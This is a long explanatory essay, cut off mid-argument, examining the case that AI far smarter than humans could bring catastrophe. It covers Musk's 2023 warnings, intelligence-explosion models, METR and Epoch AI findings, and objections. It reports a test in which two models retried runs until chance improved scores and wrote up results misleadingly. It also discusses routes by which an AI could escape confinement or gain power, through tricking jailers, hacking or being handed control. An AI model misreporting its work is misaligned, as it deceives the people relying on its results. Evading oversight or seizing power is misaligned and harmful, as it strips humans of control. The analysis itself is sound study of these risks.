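# Why some people warn that AI far smarter than humans could bring civilisational catastrophe

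## What Musk warned of in 2023 and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence may one day far exceed human intelligence, and some researchers, engineers and public figures think that human civilisation might not survive if it does. The British statistician I. J. Good published a version of this worry in 1965, and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published another in 1993. Elon Musk was one of the people who brought it to a mass audience in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

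Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He invested early in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought, and helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 before leaving its board in 2018. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (Pastis, 2023) quotes a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which Musk compared AI developers to the man in the story who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. In 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He contrasted it with car accidents and faulty drugs, which he said harm some people in a society but do not destroy the society itself. He drew much the same contrast in 2023.

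### The statements, March to November

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. The letter was dated 22 March, and a week later more than 1,100 people had signed it (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, 2023). The count later passed 31,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest award in computing (The Decoder, *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*).

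The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to pause, publicly and verifiably, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make the systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter justified the pause by citing a race to build digital minds that no one, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control". That complaint concerned the systems of March 2023, none of which was smarter than people in every area.

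No pause followed. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) collected the objections. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that year to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would simply happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thought debating extinction by a superintelligence was an absurd use of everyone's time. Musk told CNBC (2023) in May that a friend, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had wanted him to sign, and that he "knew it would be futile" but wanted his recommendation on record.

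His best-known statements come from an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News broadcast in two parts on 17 and 18 April. Musk called AI more dangerous than mismanaged aircraft design or bad car production, because it has "the potential of civilization destruction". He said the probability was "non-trivial", however small one might regard it. Duffy and Maruf quote these words for CNN in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, as does Halon (2023) for Fox News in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*. Some other outlets print "civilizational".

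Musk's remarks on prediction are less well sourced. He asked what happens when "something vastly smarter than the smartest person comes along in silicon form", and answered that this was very hard to predict. He called this the singularity and compared it to a black hole, "because you don't know what happens after that". The Observer-Reporter and NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* carry the whole passage, while Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* includes only the sentence about how hard it is to predict. There is little reason to doubt the rest, since Musk repeated the thought a month later and CNBC published the transcript.

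In that interview, on 16 May, David Faber asked him how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk replied that people call the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) a singularity because it is "so hard to predict what will happen after that". He saw a strong probability that AI would make life much better and "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity". A week later, at a Wall Street Journal conference for chief executives, he again called annihilation unlikely, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says it's not impossible for AI to control humanity* (2023). He also described an outcome in which AI takes control to keep humans safe and becomes an "uber-nanny". Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI* quotes him at the same event on the risk of an AI that "either eliminates or constrains humanity's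 growth".

On 12 July, less than four months after the letter, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. The company was formed before the letter, on 9 March, according to a Nevada business filing that the Associated Press described in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). On the evening of the launch, Musk explained himself in an online conversation with two members of Congress. In remarks that appear in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, he said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but he did not think this realistic, so he had decided to build an AI in what he considered a good way, by making it "maximally curious". Two days later he described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence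 of aliens’* (2023).

Musk is racing to build the technology he warns about, so it is fair to wonder how much he fears it. But his sincerity has little bearing on whether his argument is sound. Other people made the argument before him, and it would be just as strong or weak if he had never founded a company.

On 13 September he took the warning to a closed meeting of senators and technology executives in Washington. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, cites someone in the room who said Musk told the senators to worry less about self-driving cars and more about what he called deeper AI, which would run in data centres large enough to see from space. Musk told reporters outside that the chance that AI "will kill us all" was "above zero". According to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023), he then said "I think the chance is low" and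 urged people to consider how fragile human civilisation is.

Musk made his last statements of the year at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’ to humanity* reports at length what he told the PA news agency on the first day. He said humans are "not stronger or faster than other creatures", only more intelligent, and now they face something far more intelligent than themselves. "It's not clear to me if we can control such a thing", he said, adding in the same sentence that people could aspire to guide it in a direction that benefits humanity (also reported in The National, 2023). He called AI an existential risk, perhaps the most pressing one, and asked for a neutral "third-party referee" who could watch the leading companies and sound an alarm.

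The next day he spoke on stage with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Lancaster House in London (Henshall, 2023). The transcript in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* shows that he was more optimistic there. He predicted an AI that "far exceeds human intelligence", wording that Fortune (2023) confirms, and an age of abundance in which nobody needs a job. He thought AI would be a force for good on balance, though the probability of it going bad was "not zero percent".

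### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the July conversation, Musk defined it as an AI "smarter than any human at anything". His definition covers every task, but a machine that only narrowly beat the best human at each one would meet it. He added that such a machine need not be smarter than all humans combined, especially humans with computers and phones. The argument requires an AI that is far smarter than humans, which fits the phrases Musk used elsewhere, "vastly smarter" to Carlson and "far smarter" at Bletchley Park.

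Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future fail. Journalists often use the word only for the moment when AI overtakes people. Musk kept Vinge's point about prediction and compared the singularity to a black hole. The comparison is vivid but slightly confused, because in physics the boundary from which no signal returns is the event horizon, and the singularity lies somewhere inside it. The comparison conveys that an observer cannot know what comes next, which on its own gives no more reason to expect a terrible future than a wonderful one.

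A civilisational catastrophe is harm that ends or permanently cripples organised human society, with or without extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The two overlap a good deal, but they are not the same. If states, trade and farming collapsed and the survivors rebuilt over the following thousand years, organised society would have ended for a time, but humanity's long-run prospects would not have. Under the most comfortable form of Musk's uber-nanny, everyone would be alive and well fed but permanently supervised, and most of what people might have done with their future would be lost.

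"Civilization destruction" could happen without everyone dying, and Musk described it as a possibility, a fairly remote one in his own estimate. In May, June, July and November he said that a good outcome was more likely. His description of the bad outcome also changed, from the end of civilisation in April to the end of humanity or the stunting of its growth in May and everyone's death in September. These claims need different evidence, and the mildest is much easier to argue for than the worst.

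Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Musk came closest to this idea when he talked about a genie, both in May and with Sunak. He said that a genie that can grant any wish can do anything, and that such stories usually end badly. This could happen because the genie grants a wish exactly as worded and the wisher regrets it, or because the genie has purposes of its own. A misaligned system may be too weak to do much damage, while a malicious user may do a great deal of damage with a perfectly aligned one.

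### The argument in six steps

Musk spoke off the cuff and never set his case out in order. Put together from the statements above, it runs like this:

1. AI far smarter than people is coming.
2. Intelligence is what gives humans power over other species.
3. People cannot predict what a far smarter system will do.
4. What people cannot predict they may be unable to control.
5. The possible outcomes include the destruction of civilisation.
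6. So people should act before such a system arrives.

Musk stated premise 1 outright many times. In July 2023 he expected superintelligence within five or six years, by 2028 or 2029. He was extrapolating from the improvement he had seen in OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and he told Sunak that anyone who extended the curve would arrive at an intelligence far beyond that of humans. He also said that AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year, perhaps tenfold, but he didn't say what quantity he meant, so nobody can check the figure. His date affects only how urgent the argument is.

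Premise 2 also comes from Musk. He made the point at Bletchley when he spoke of creatures that are stronger and faster than humans, and he had already made it to Carlson using chimpanzees as the example. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said more bluntly that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into very small habitats. These comparisons are about animals. Applying the premise to machines requires the further premise that a system that surpassed humans in intelligence would gain the kind of power over them that humans have over gorillas. Musk takes this for granted, but it is a substantial claim. A computer program starts out with no hands, money or legal standing, and someone has to explain how intelligence would make up for that.

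Premise 3 differs slightly from what Musk said. He said it is hard to predict what will happen after the singularity, which is a claim about the future of the world, while the premise is about the behaviour of one system. Someone might know a machine's aims very well and still have no idea what the world will look like after the machine has pursued them for ten years.

Musk also gave two separate reasons for thinking AI unpredictable. With Carlson and on CNBC, he said it was because AI would be smarter than humans. With Sunak, he said it was because AI is opaque. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line and see what each line will do, but a neural network is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers" that one can test only by running it. Opacity is also the complaint in the pause letter, and it applies even to quite stupid systems. Better tools for reading the numbers would reduce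 opacity, but it is much harder to say whether they would help against a mind that thinks of things its makers cannot, so the two reasons need separate examination.

Premise 4 has the weakest support in the record. Musk said that a smarter AI would be hard to predict, and on another occasion that it might be impossible to control, but at Bletchley he based his doubt about control on the difference in intelligence and did not mention prediction. The letter puts "predict" and "control" in the same phrase without deriving one from the other. The inference from unpredictable to uncontrollable therefore has to be supplied, and it is not obviously valid. An employer often cannot predict how a specialist will solve a problem but can still dismiss the specialist. The argument needs a reason why that sort of control would fail against a superintelligence, leaving AI systems acting outside anyone's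 control with no way for people to regain it. In 2023 Musk did not treat this as settled. He told Carlson that the government might want the ability to cut the power to data centres, and a "hardware off switch" in case software commands stopped working, which suggests he thought that control might fail but might also be kept. He has since become more pessimistic, and in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) he expects humans to have lost control within ten years.

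Musk explicitly asserted premise 5 as a possibility, but he did not give a mechanism. He told CNBC little more than "It goes wrong", and the fact that nobody can foresee or stop a system does not show that it would do anything terrible. The usual explanation is misalignment: if a system is powerful enough and pursues something other than what people want, it may ruin them by succeeding. Musk's primates suggest how this could happen without malice, since humans did not need to hate gorillas to take their forests. But he did not make the argument from misalignment himself in 2023. He also warned about fake accounts, deepfakes, elections and weapons, but those dangers come from people using AI as a tool and would exist even if premises 1 to 4 were all false.

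He did give an argument for the conclusion in the Carlson interview. He said governments usually regulate after something terrible has happened, and with AI that may be too late because "the AI may be in control at that point". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on an unstated value judgement that a small chance of an enormous loss justifies accepting a smaller but certain loss now. Sunak stated this judgement at the time of the summit, in an ITV interview that The Independent also reported. He said that no one could be certain about the risk and that many experts thought it was not remotely going to happen, but that leaders had to act on even a small possibility of something on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

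If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, it is also hard to know which precautions would work against one, a difficulty neither man raised. Musk's proposals in 2023 were mostly aimed at learning more about AI. He proposed an agency that would first seek insight into the technology, then ask the industry for its opinion, and only then propose rules. In July he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving on to oversight, and in the same conversation he estimated that superintelligence was five or six years away.

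## What "far smarter than humans" means and why it would bring power

Musk's first two premises are that AI far smarter than people is coming, and that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence. Both are vague until "smarter" is defined. A machine could outdo people by thinking faster, by working as thousands of copies at once, or by thinking better than any person can. Engineers would achieve each of these in a different way, and each would give the machine a different advantage.

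### Speed, numbers and quality

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "weakly superhuman" for a mind that surpasses humans only in speed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape within some years, as the prisoner experienced them. Ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the masters.

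The figure of a million is only an illustration, and such a speed-up also lengthens the prisoner's wait for anything it needs from outside. If a jailer takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost four months. A week-long laboratory experiment takes 19,000 years. So speed helps most in work that is all thinking, such as mathematics or programming, and much less in drug trials or building chip factories. Speed also can't create a way out where none exists. Vinge told the story to answer the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. It works as an answer only if some message from the prisoner would persuade or trick a jailer into opening the door. That is likely with human jailers, but it depends on the jailers and the confinement as much as on speed.

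The simplest advantage AI would have is numbers. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human engineer, and nobody can duplicate one. A company that has trained a good AI engineer can run as many copies as it has chips for, all starting at once with the same skills. Musk's remark that a superintelligence need not outthink all humans combined is less reassuring if many copies of it can run at once. But copies also share their blind spots. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has warned that when scientists all rely on the same or similar AI models, their ideas become more alike, but suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies now rushing into AI-led research. A thousand copies of a mediocre AI mathematician might check many cases without ever having the idea that a proof needs.

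Vinge distinguished "strong superhumanity", which means better thought, from the weak kind, which means only more of it. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence rested on the weak kind, and he found it hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like. Nobody has built such a mind, so the evidence that it is possible is indirect: humans have thoughts that dogs cannot, and there is no known reason why human intelligence should be the upper limit.

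Machines have already surpassed humans in some narrow fields. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), lists chess, Go and, increasingly, formal mathematics. In these fields a program can generate endless practice material and check its own answers perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Naam doubts that superhuman skill in these fields carries over to judgement in others, since even the strongest models need far more training data than a person does and still fail at things people find easy.

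The claim about power may not require the strong kind, though. AI that was only as good as a capable human expert at most things could still get a great deal done if it ran fast and in large numbers.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought that machines would get from human level to far beyond it by designing better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper was not mainly a warning, and it opens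 with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000, which was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The loop requires less than Good's definition suggests. It depends on skill at AI research, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. A system could run the loop even if it were very bad at other things, such as diplomacy.

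Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and here he went too fast. Suppose each machine can improve on its predecessor, but by a smaller margin each time or after a longer search. Then progress continues and nothing explodes. A simple equation shows what the outcome depends on. Let I be the AI's skill at AI research, starting at 1, and measure time t in years:

dI/dt = I^p

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent p describes whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder, relative to the skill available to achieve it.

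- With p = 0.5, the first doubling of skill takes ten months and every later doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. A thousandfold improvement takes 61 years.
- With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months and every later doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. A thousandfold improvement takes 23 months, and a month later the equation reaches infinity.

At the dividing line, p = 1, every doubling takes eight months, so the thousandfold improvement takes about seven years. Real improvement can't become infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, has to limit it first.

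In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in effect split the exponent p into two parts. He set the speed of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If AI does the designing, both quantities depend on its intelligence, I. If effort grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, then p is a minus b, and an explosion requires a to exceed b by more than 1. That could happen even while the problems get harder, if a better AI also runs faster and needs less computing power, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers as well as cleverer ones. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports Bostrom's own worked example, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

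### Thorstad's case against it

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively. Proponents of an intelligence explosion usually have in mind machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. He argues that faster growth, sustained for that long, is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth tends to stop. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026, but the population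 this year is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad's best argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research behind each doubling became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, which leaves the harder ones however smart the anglers are.

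Someone who believes in the explosion can accept all of this, because it concerns only b, the growth in difficulty. The chip example even helps their case. Productivity fell eighteenfold, but the doublings continued because the industry kept adding engineers and money. Thorstad replies that nobody can keep adding them forever, which is true of human engineers. But when the researchers are software, each advance can enlarge the research staff. An explosion then depends on whether the staff grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which the fishing pond analogy doesn't show.

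Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of it can run arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Factories, power stations and long training runs look like good candidates for the slow tenth, and Thorstad adds that chips are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten atoms across. This is a strong argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against Musk's worry, since AI research at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

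Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear gains in performance, on measures such as chess ratings and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. How fast intelligence grows depends heavily on how it is measured. Thorstad partly recognises this and invites his opponents to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. At least one candidate has since appeared, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives the figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025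 and twelve hours in early 2026, which is a doubling every four to five months. This is exponential growth, though task length is not a measure of intelligence as such, and computing power also grew enormously over those years.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticises the positive case for p being at least 1. Chalmers had proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person and produced a computer, while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design anything similar.

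So nobody has shown from first principles that p is greater than 1, and Thorstad has not shown that it is less. Finding out requires looking at what AI actually contributes to AI research.

### What AI adds to AI research today

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI measured their results against a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

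GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent once Epoch accounted for that. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method's gain, so they seem to have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. This is a single task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

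Other results fit the same pattern, in which AI currently does the easier work faster than humans do but has trouble with the harder work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the resulting research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one small, heavily used program more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task noted that it used a strategy similar to the best human ones but executed it better. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, however, people came up with a new training method that cut the time by 21 per cent.

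METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

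There are good reasons for caution about this report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the models' abilities. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had no confidence in that conclusion. Employees said they were about twelve times as productive with the newest internal model, which METR treated as very weak evidence. However, the investigators do not seem to have sought a dramatic result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder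 of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

People at Anthropic choose the direction of research and use AI mostly as an assistant, so models that fail to invent a training method can still double a laboratory's pace. This also means that AI is not yet improving itself without people. Naam cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. In OpenAI's internal data, models finish research tasks of roughly 15 minutes unaided four times out of five. The comparable figure for a leading model on METR's coding tests is about three hours. Naam estimates from such figures that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He wrote in September,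 before METR's report, and says that he could easily be wrong.

We can't infer p from the doubling either, because a capable new assistant speeds up any workplace, whatever the value of p. In an explosion, the speed-up would keep growing as the models improved, and one year of noisy data from one company is too little to tell whether that is happening.

### Forecasts of when it arrives

The boldest well-documented forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027". The group counts AI as a superhuman researcher once a company would rather do its research with AI and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged that this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance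 that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task, which is roughly what this report means by superintelligence, will exist before 2028.

They used several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", their term for skill at choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster AI makes employees work gives the middle of 2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's automation chart gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs in which AI has already sped up progress by as much as METR's report implies, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on figures from inside the same company.

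The group's record is another reason not to take the months in its forecasts seriously. The December 2025 version of its model put automated coding at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034, as Isshiki reported for the Japanese site @IT. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, changed little. Even the most aggressive version of the model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that they now infer from METR's data. A forecast that can shorten by several years in eleven months could lengthen again by as much. To its credit, the group publishes its misses, and in the latest one it expected too little progress.

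Others are more cautious about the date but don't dismiss it. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do everything human workers do, better and more cheaply, by 2047. Musk's guess of 2028 or 2029 seemed far too early compared with that survey, but some specialists now guess even earlier dates.

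Premise 1 does not depend on any of these dates or on the explosion. Steady progress at today's rate would also produce machines far smarter than people, only later and with more warning. Thorstad's argument bears on how much time people would have to react, which matters a great deal, but not on whether such machines would arrive.

### What the chimpanzees show

Chimpanzees are much stronger than people, but people decide where they can live. Musk takes this to show that intelligence determines which species is in charge, and Vinge made the same point thirty years earlier. Good had imagined an ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people would need. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

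Vinge also suggested why intelligence has this effect. Other animals mostly solve problems at the speed of natural selection. Humans can test ideas in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. They can invent spears, traps and fences within a lifetime, while other animals' bodies and instincts need thousands of generations to adapt. If machines can test ideas much faster and better than people, people will likewise adapt too late.

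One objection is that brains alone did not make humans dominant. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years in scattered bands, with little power over the world around them. Their culture then changed as they developed farming, writing, states, and the habit of passing on what one generation had learned to the next. Even now, a clever adult alone and naked in a forest full of chimpanzees would pose little threat to them. On this view, human power belongs to societies, and intelligence alone would not give a machine a society.

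This corrects Musk's version, in which one primate got smarter and pushed the others aside, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Chimpanzees have had at least as long to build up a culture of their own and have got only as far as cracking nuts with stones, so intelligence seems to be part of what lets culture accumulate. And if power comes from shared knowledge, AI systems start with most of it, because developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Developers can also give whatever one copy learns to all the others.

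AI systems do not inherit institutions. Courts, banks and armies answer to people, and a program cannot own a house. It therefore matters how intelligence would bring AI power. Among humans the two are only loosely related, and the cleverest people do not run most countries. Thorstad asks why anyone should credit very intelligent machines with godlike powers. In some tasks, more intelligence also stops helping beyond a certain point. For example, a careful ten-year-old can force a draw at noughts and crosses even against a superintelligence.

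Proponents answer that differences in intelligence among humans are tiny compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, so we can learn little from elections and salaries about how much power a large gap would bring.

Nobody can say much more than that, since nobody has yet met a mind far smarter than a human's. People can be more confident about particular routes to power. Much of modern life runs through computers, where a program can act without a body. It can earn money by doing paid work, pay people to do what it cannot, and break into other systems. The Indian Express notes that autonomous AI agents have already caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

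The easiest way for such an AI to gain power is for people to hand it over. Vinge thought each step in automation brought such a compelling economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else took the step first. A firm that lets a capable system run its purchasing will tend to beat one that makes the system wait for human approval. The prisoner in Vinge's story has to trick its jailers, but people confining a useful AI may keep widening its data link for their own convenience.

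Unlike chimpanzees, who had no say in how humans developed, people build and train AI systems and decide which ones to keep. How much this advantage is worth depends on how well the builders can tell what they have built. The comparison also leaves open what a machine would do with its power. Humans crowd out chimpanzees because they want land and timber, but a machine could have different goals.

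### The objection from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, offer the most developed alternative to this picture. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that it will change the world at the pace of earlier tools. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, building products, and getting people and firms to use those products and reorganise around them. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and reject scenarios of sudden takeoff.

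There is good evidence that models are less useful at work than their test results suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Narayanan points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. A year ago, many people expected that this would make output explode and engineers obsolete. Narayanan expects a similar pattern in other fields, with AI taking over the tasks people can specify and people keeping the hard-to-specify work in between. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with Mounk, he again estimated that the transformation would take decades.

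This is persuasive as a forecast about hospitals and law firms, but proponents of the warning reply that the danger could arise before such organisations adopt AI. AI companies use their own models before releasing them to the public. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased, and they had that effect without any customer reorganising its work. A feedback loop inside two or three companies could progress far while the rest of the economy was still deciding what to buy. A system would still need access to the outside world to do damage there, but access to computer networks spreads much faster than new working habits.

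Narayanan now allows for something close to this. In a 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the normal-technology view as correct unless some discontinuity arrives, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines. But he has also written that people stay in control only while the process keeps enough points at which they can oversee it, and that full recursive self-improvement could end that control. He would rather have governments regulate full recursive self-improvement than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.

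## Why people cannot predict the moves of a smarter system

Vinge first encountered the problem of predicting a smarter mind while writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee that becomes brilliant through a link to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with the same advantage. He once sent something similar to the science-fiction editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law*, an entry on the website LessWrong, reprints Vinge's account.

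An author can't work out what a far cleverer character would do without being that clever too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could destroy humanity, made this into a rule called Vinge's Law, which says that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can partly get around this, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, by having a character solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But this only makes the character faster, which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Vinge advised authors to keep far cleverer characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile.

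In his 1993 essay, Vinge applied the same difficulty to real history. He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to describe in detail what technology will do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future.

This is weak evidence about the future, because a novel needs scenes and motives that readers can follow, but a forecast can be useful without them. The same essay also discusses what life after the singularity might be like, including the possibility of human extinction, so Vinge did not treat the wall as complete. Chess provides a much better argument for premise 3, which concerns only what one system will do.

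### The imitation argument

The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Suppose someone claims they can predict its moves.

1. In any position, this person can say which move Deep Blue would make.
2. The person sits down at a board and, on every turn, makes the move that Deep Blue would make there.
3. The person's play is now the same as Deep Blue's, and so are the results.
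4. So the person is at least as good at chess as Deep Blue.

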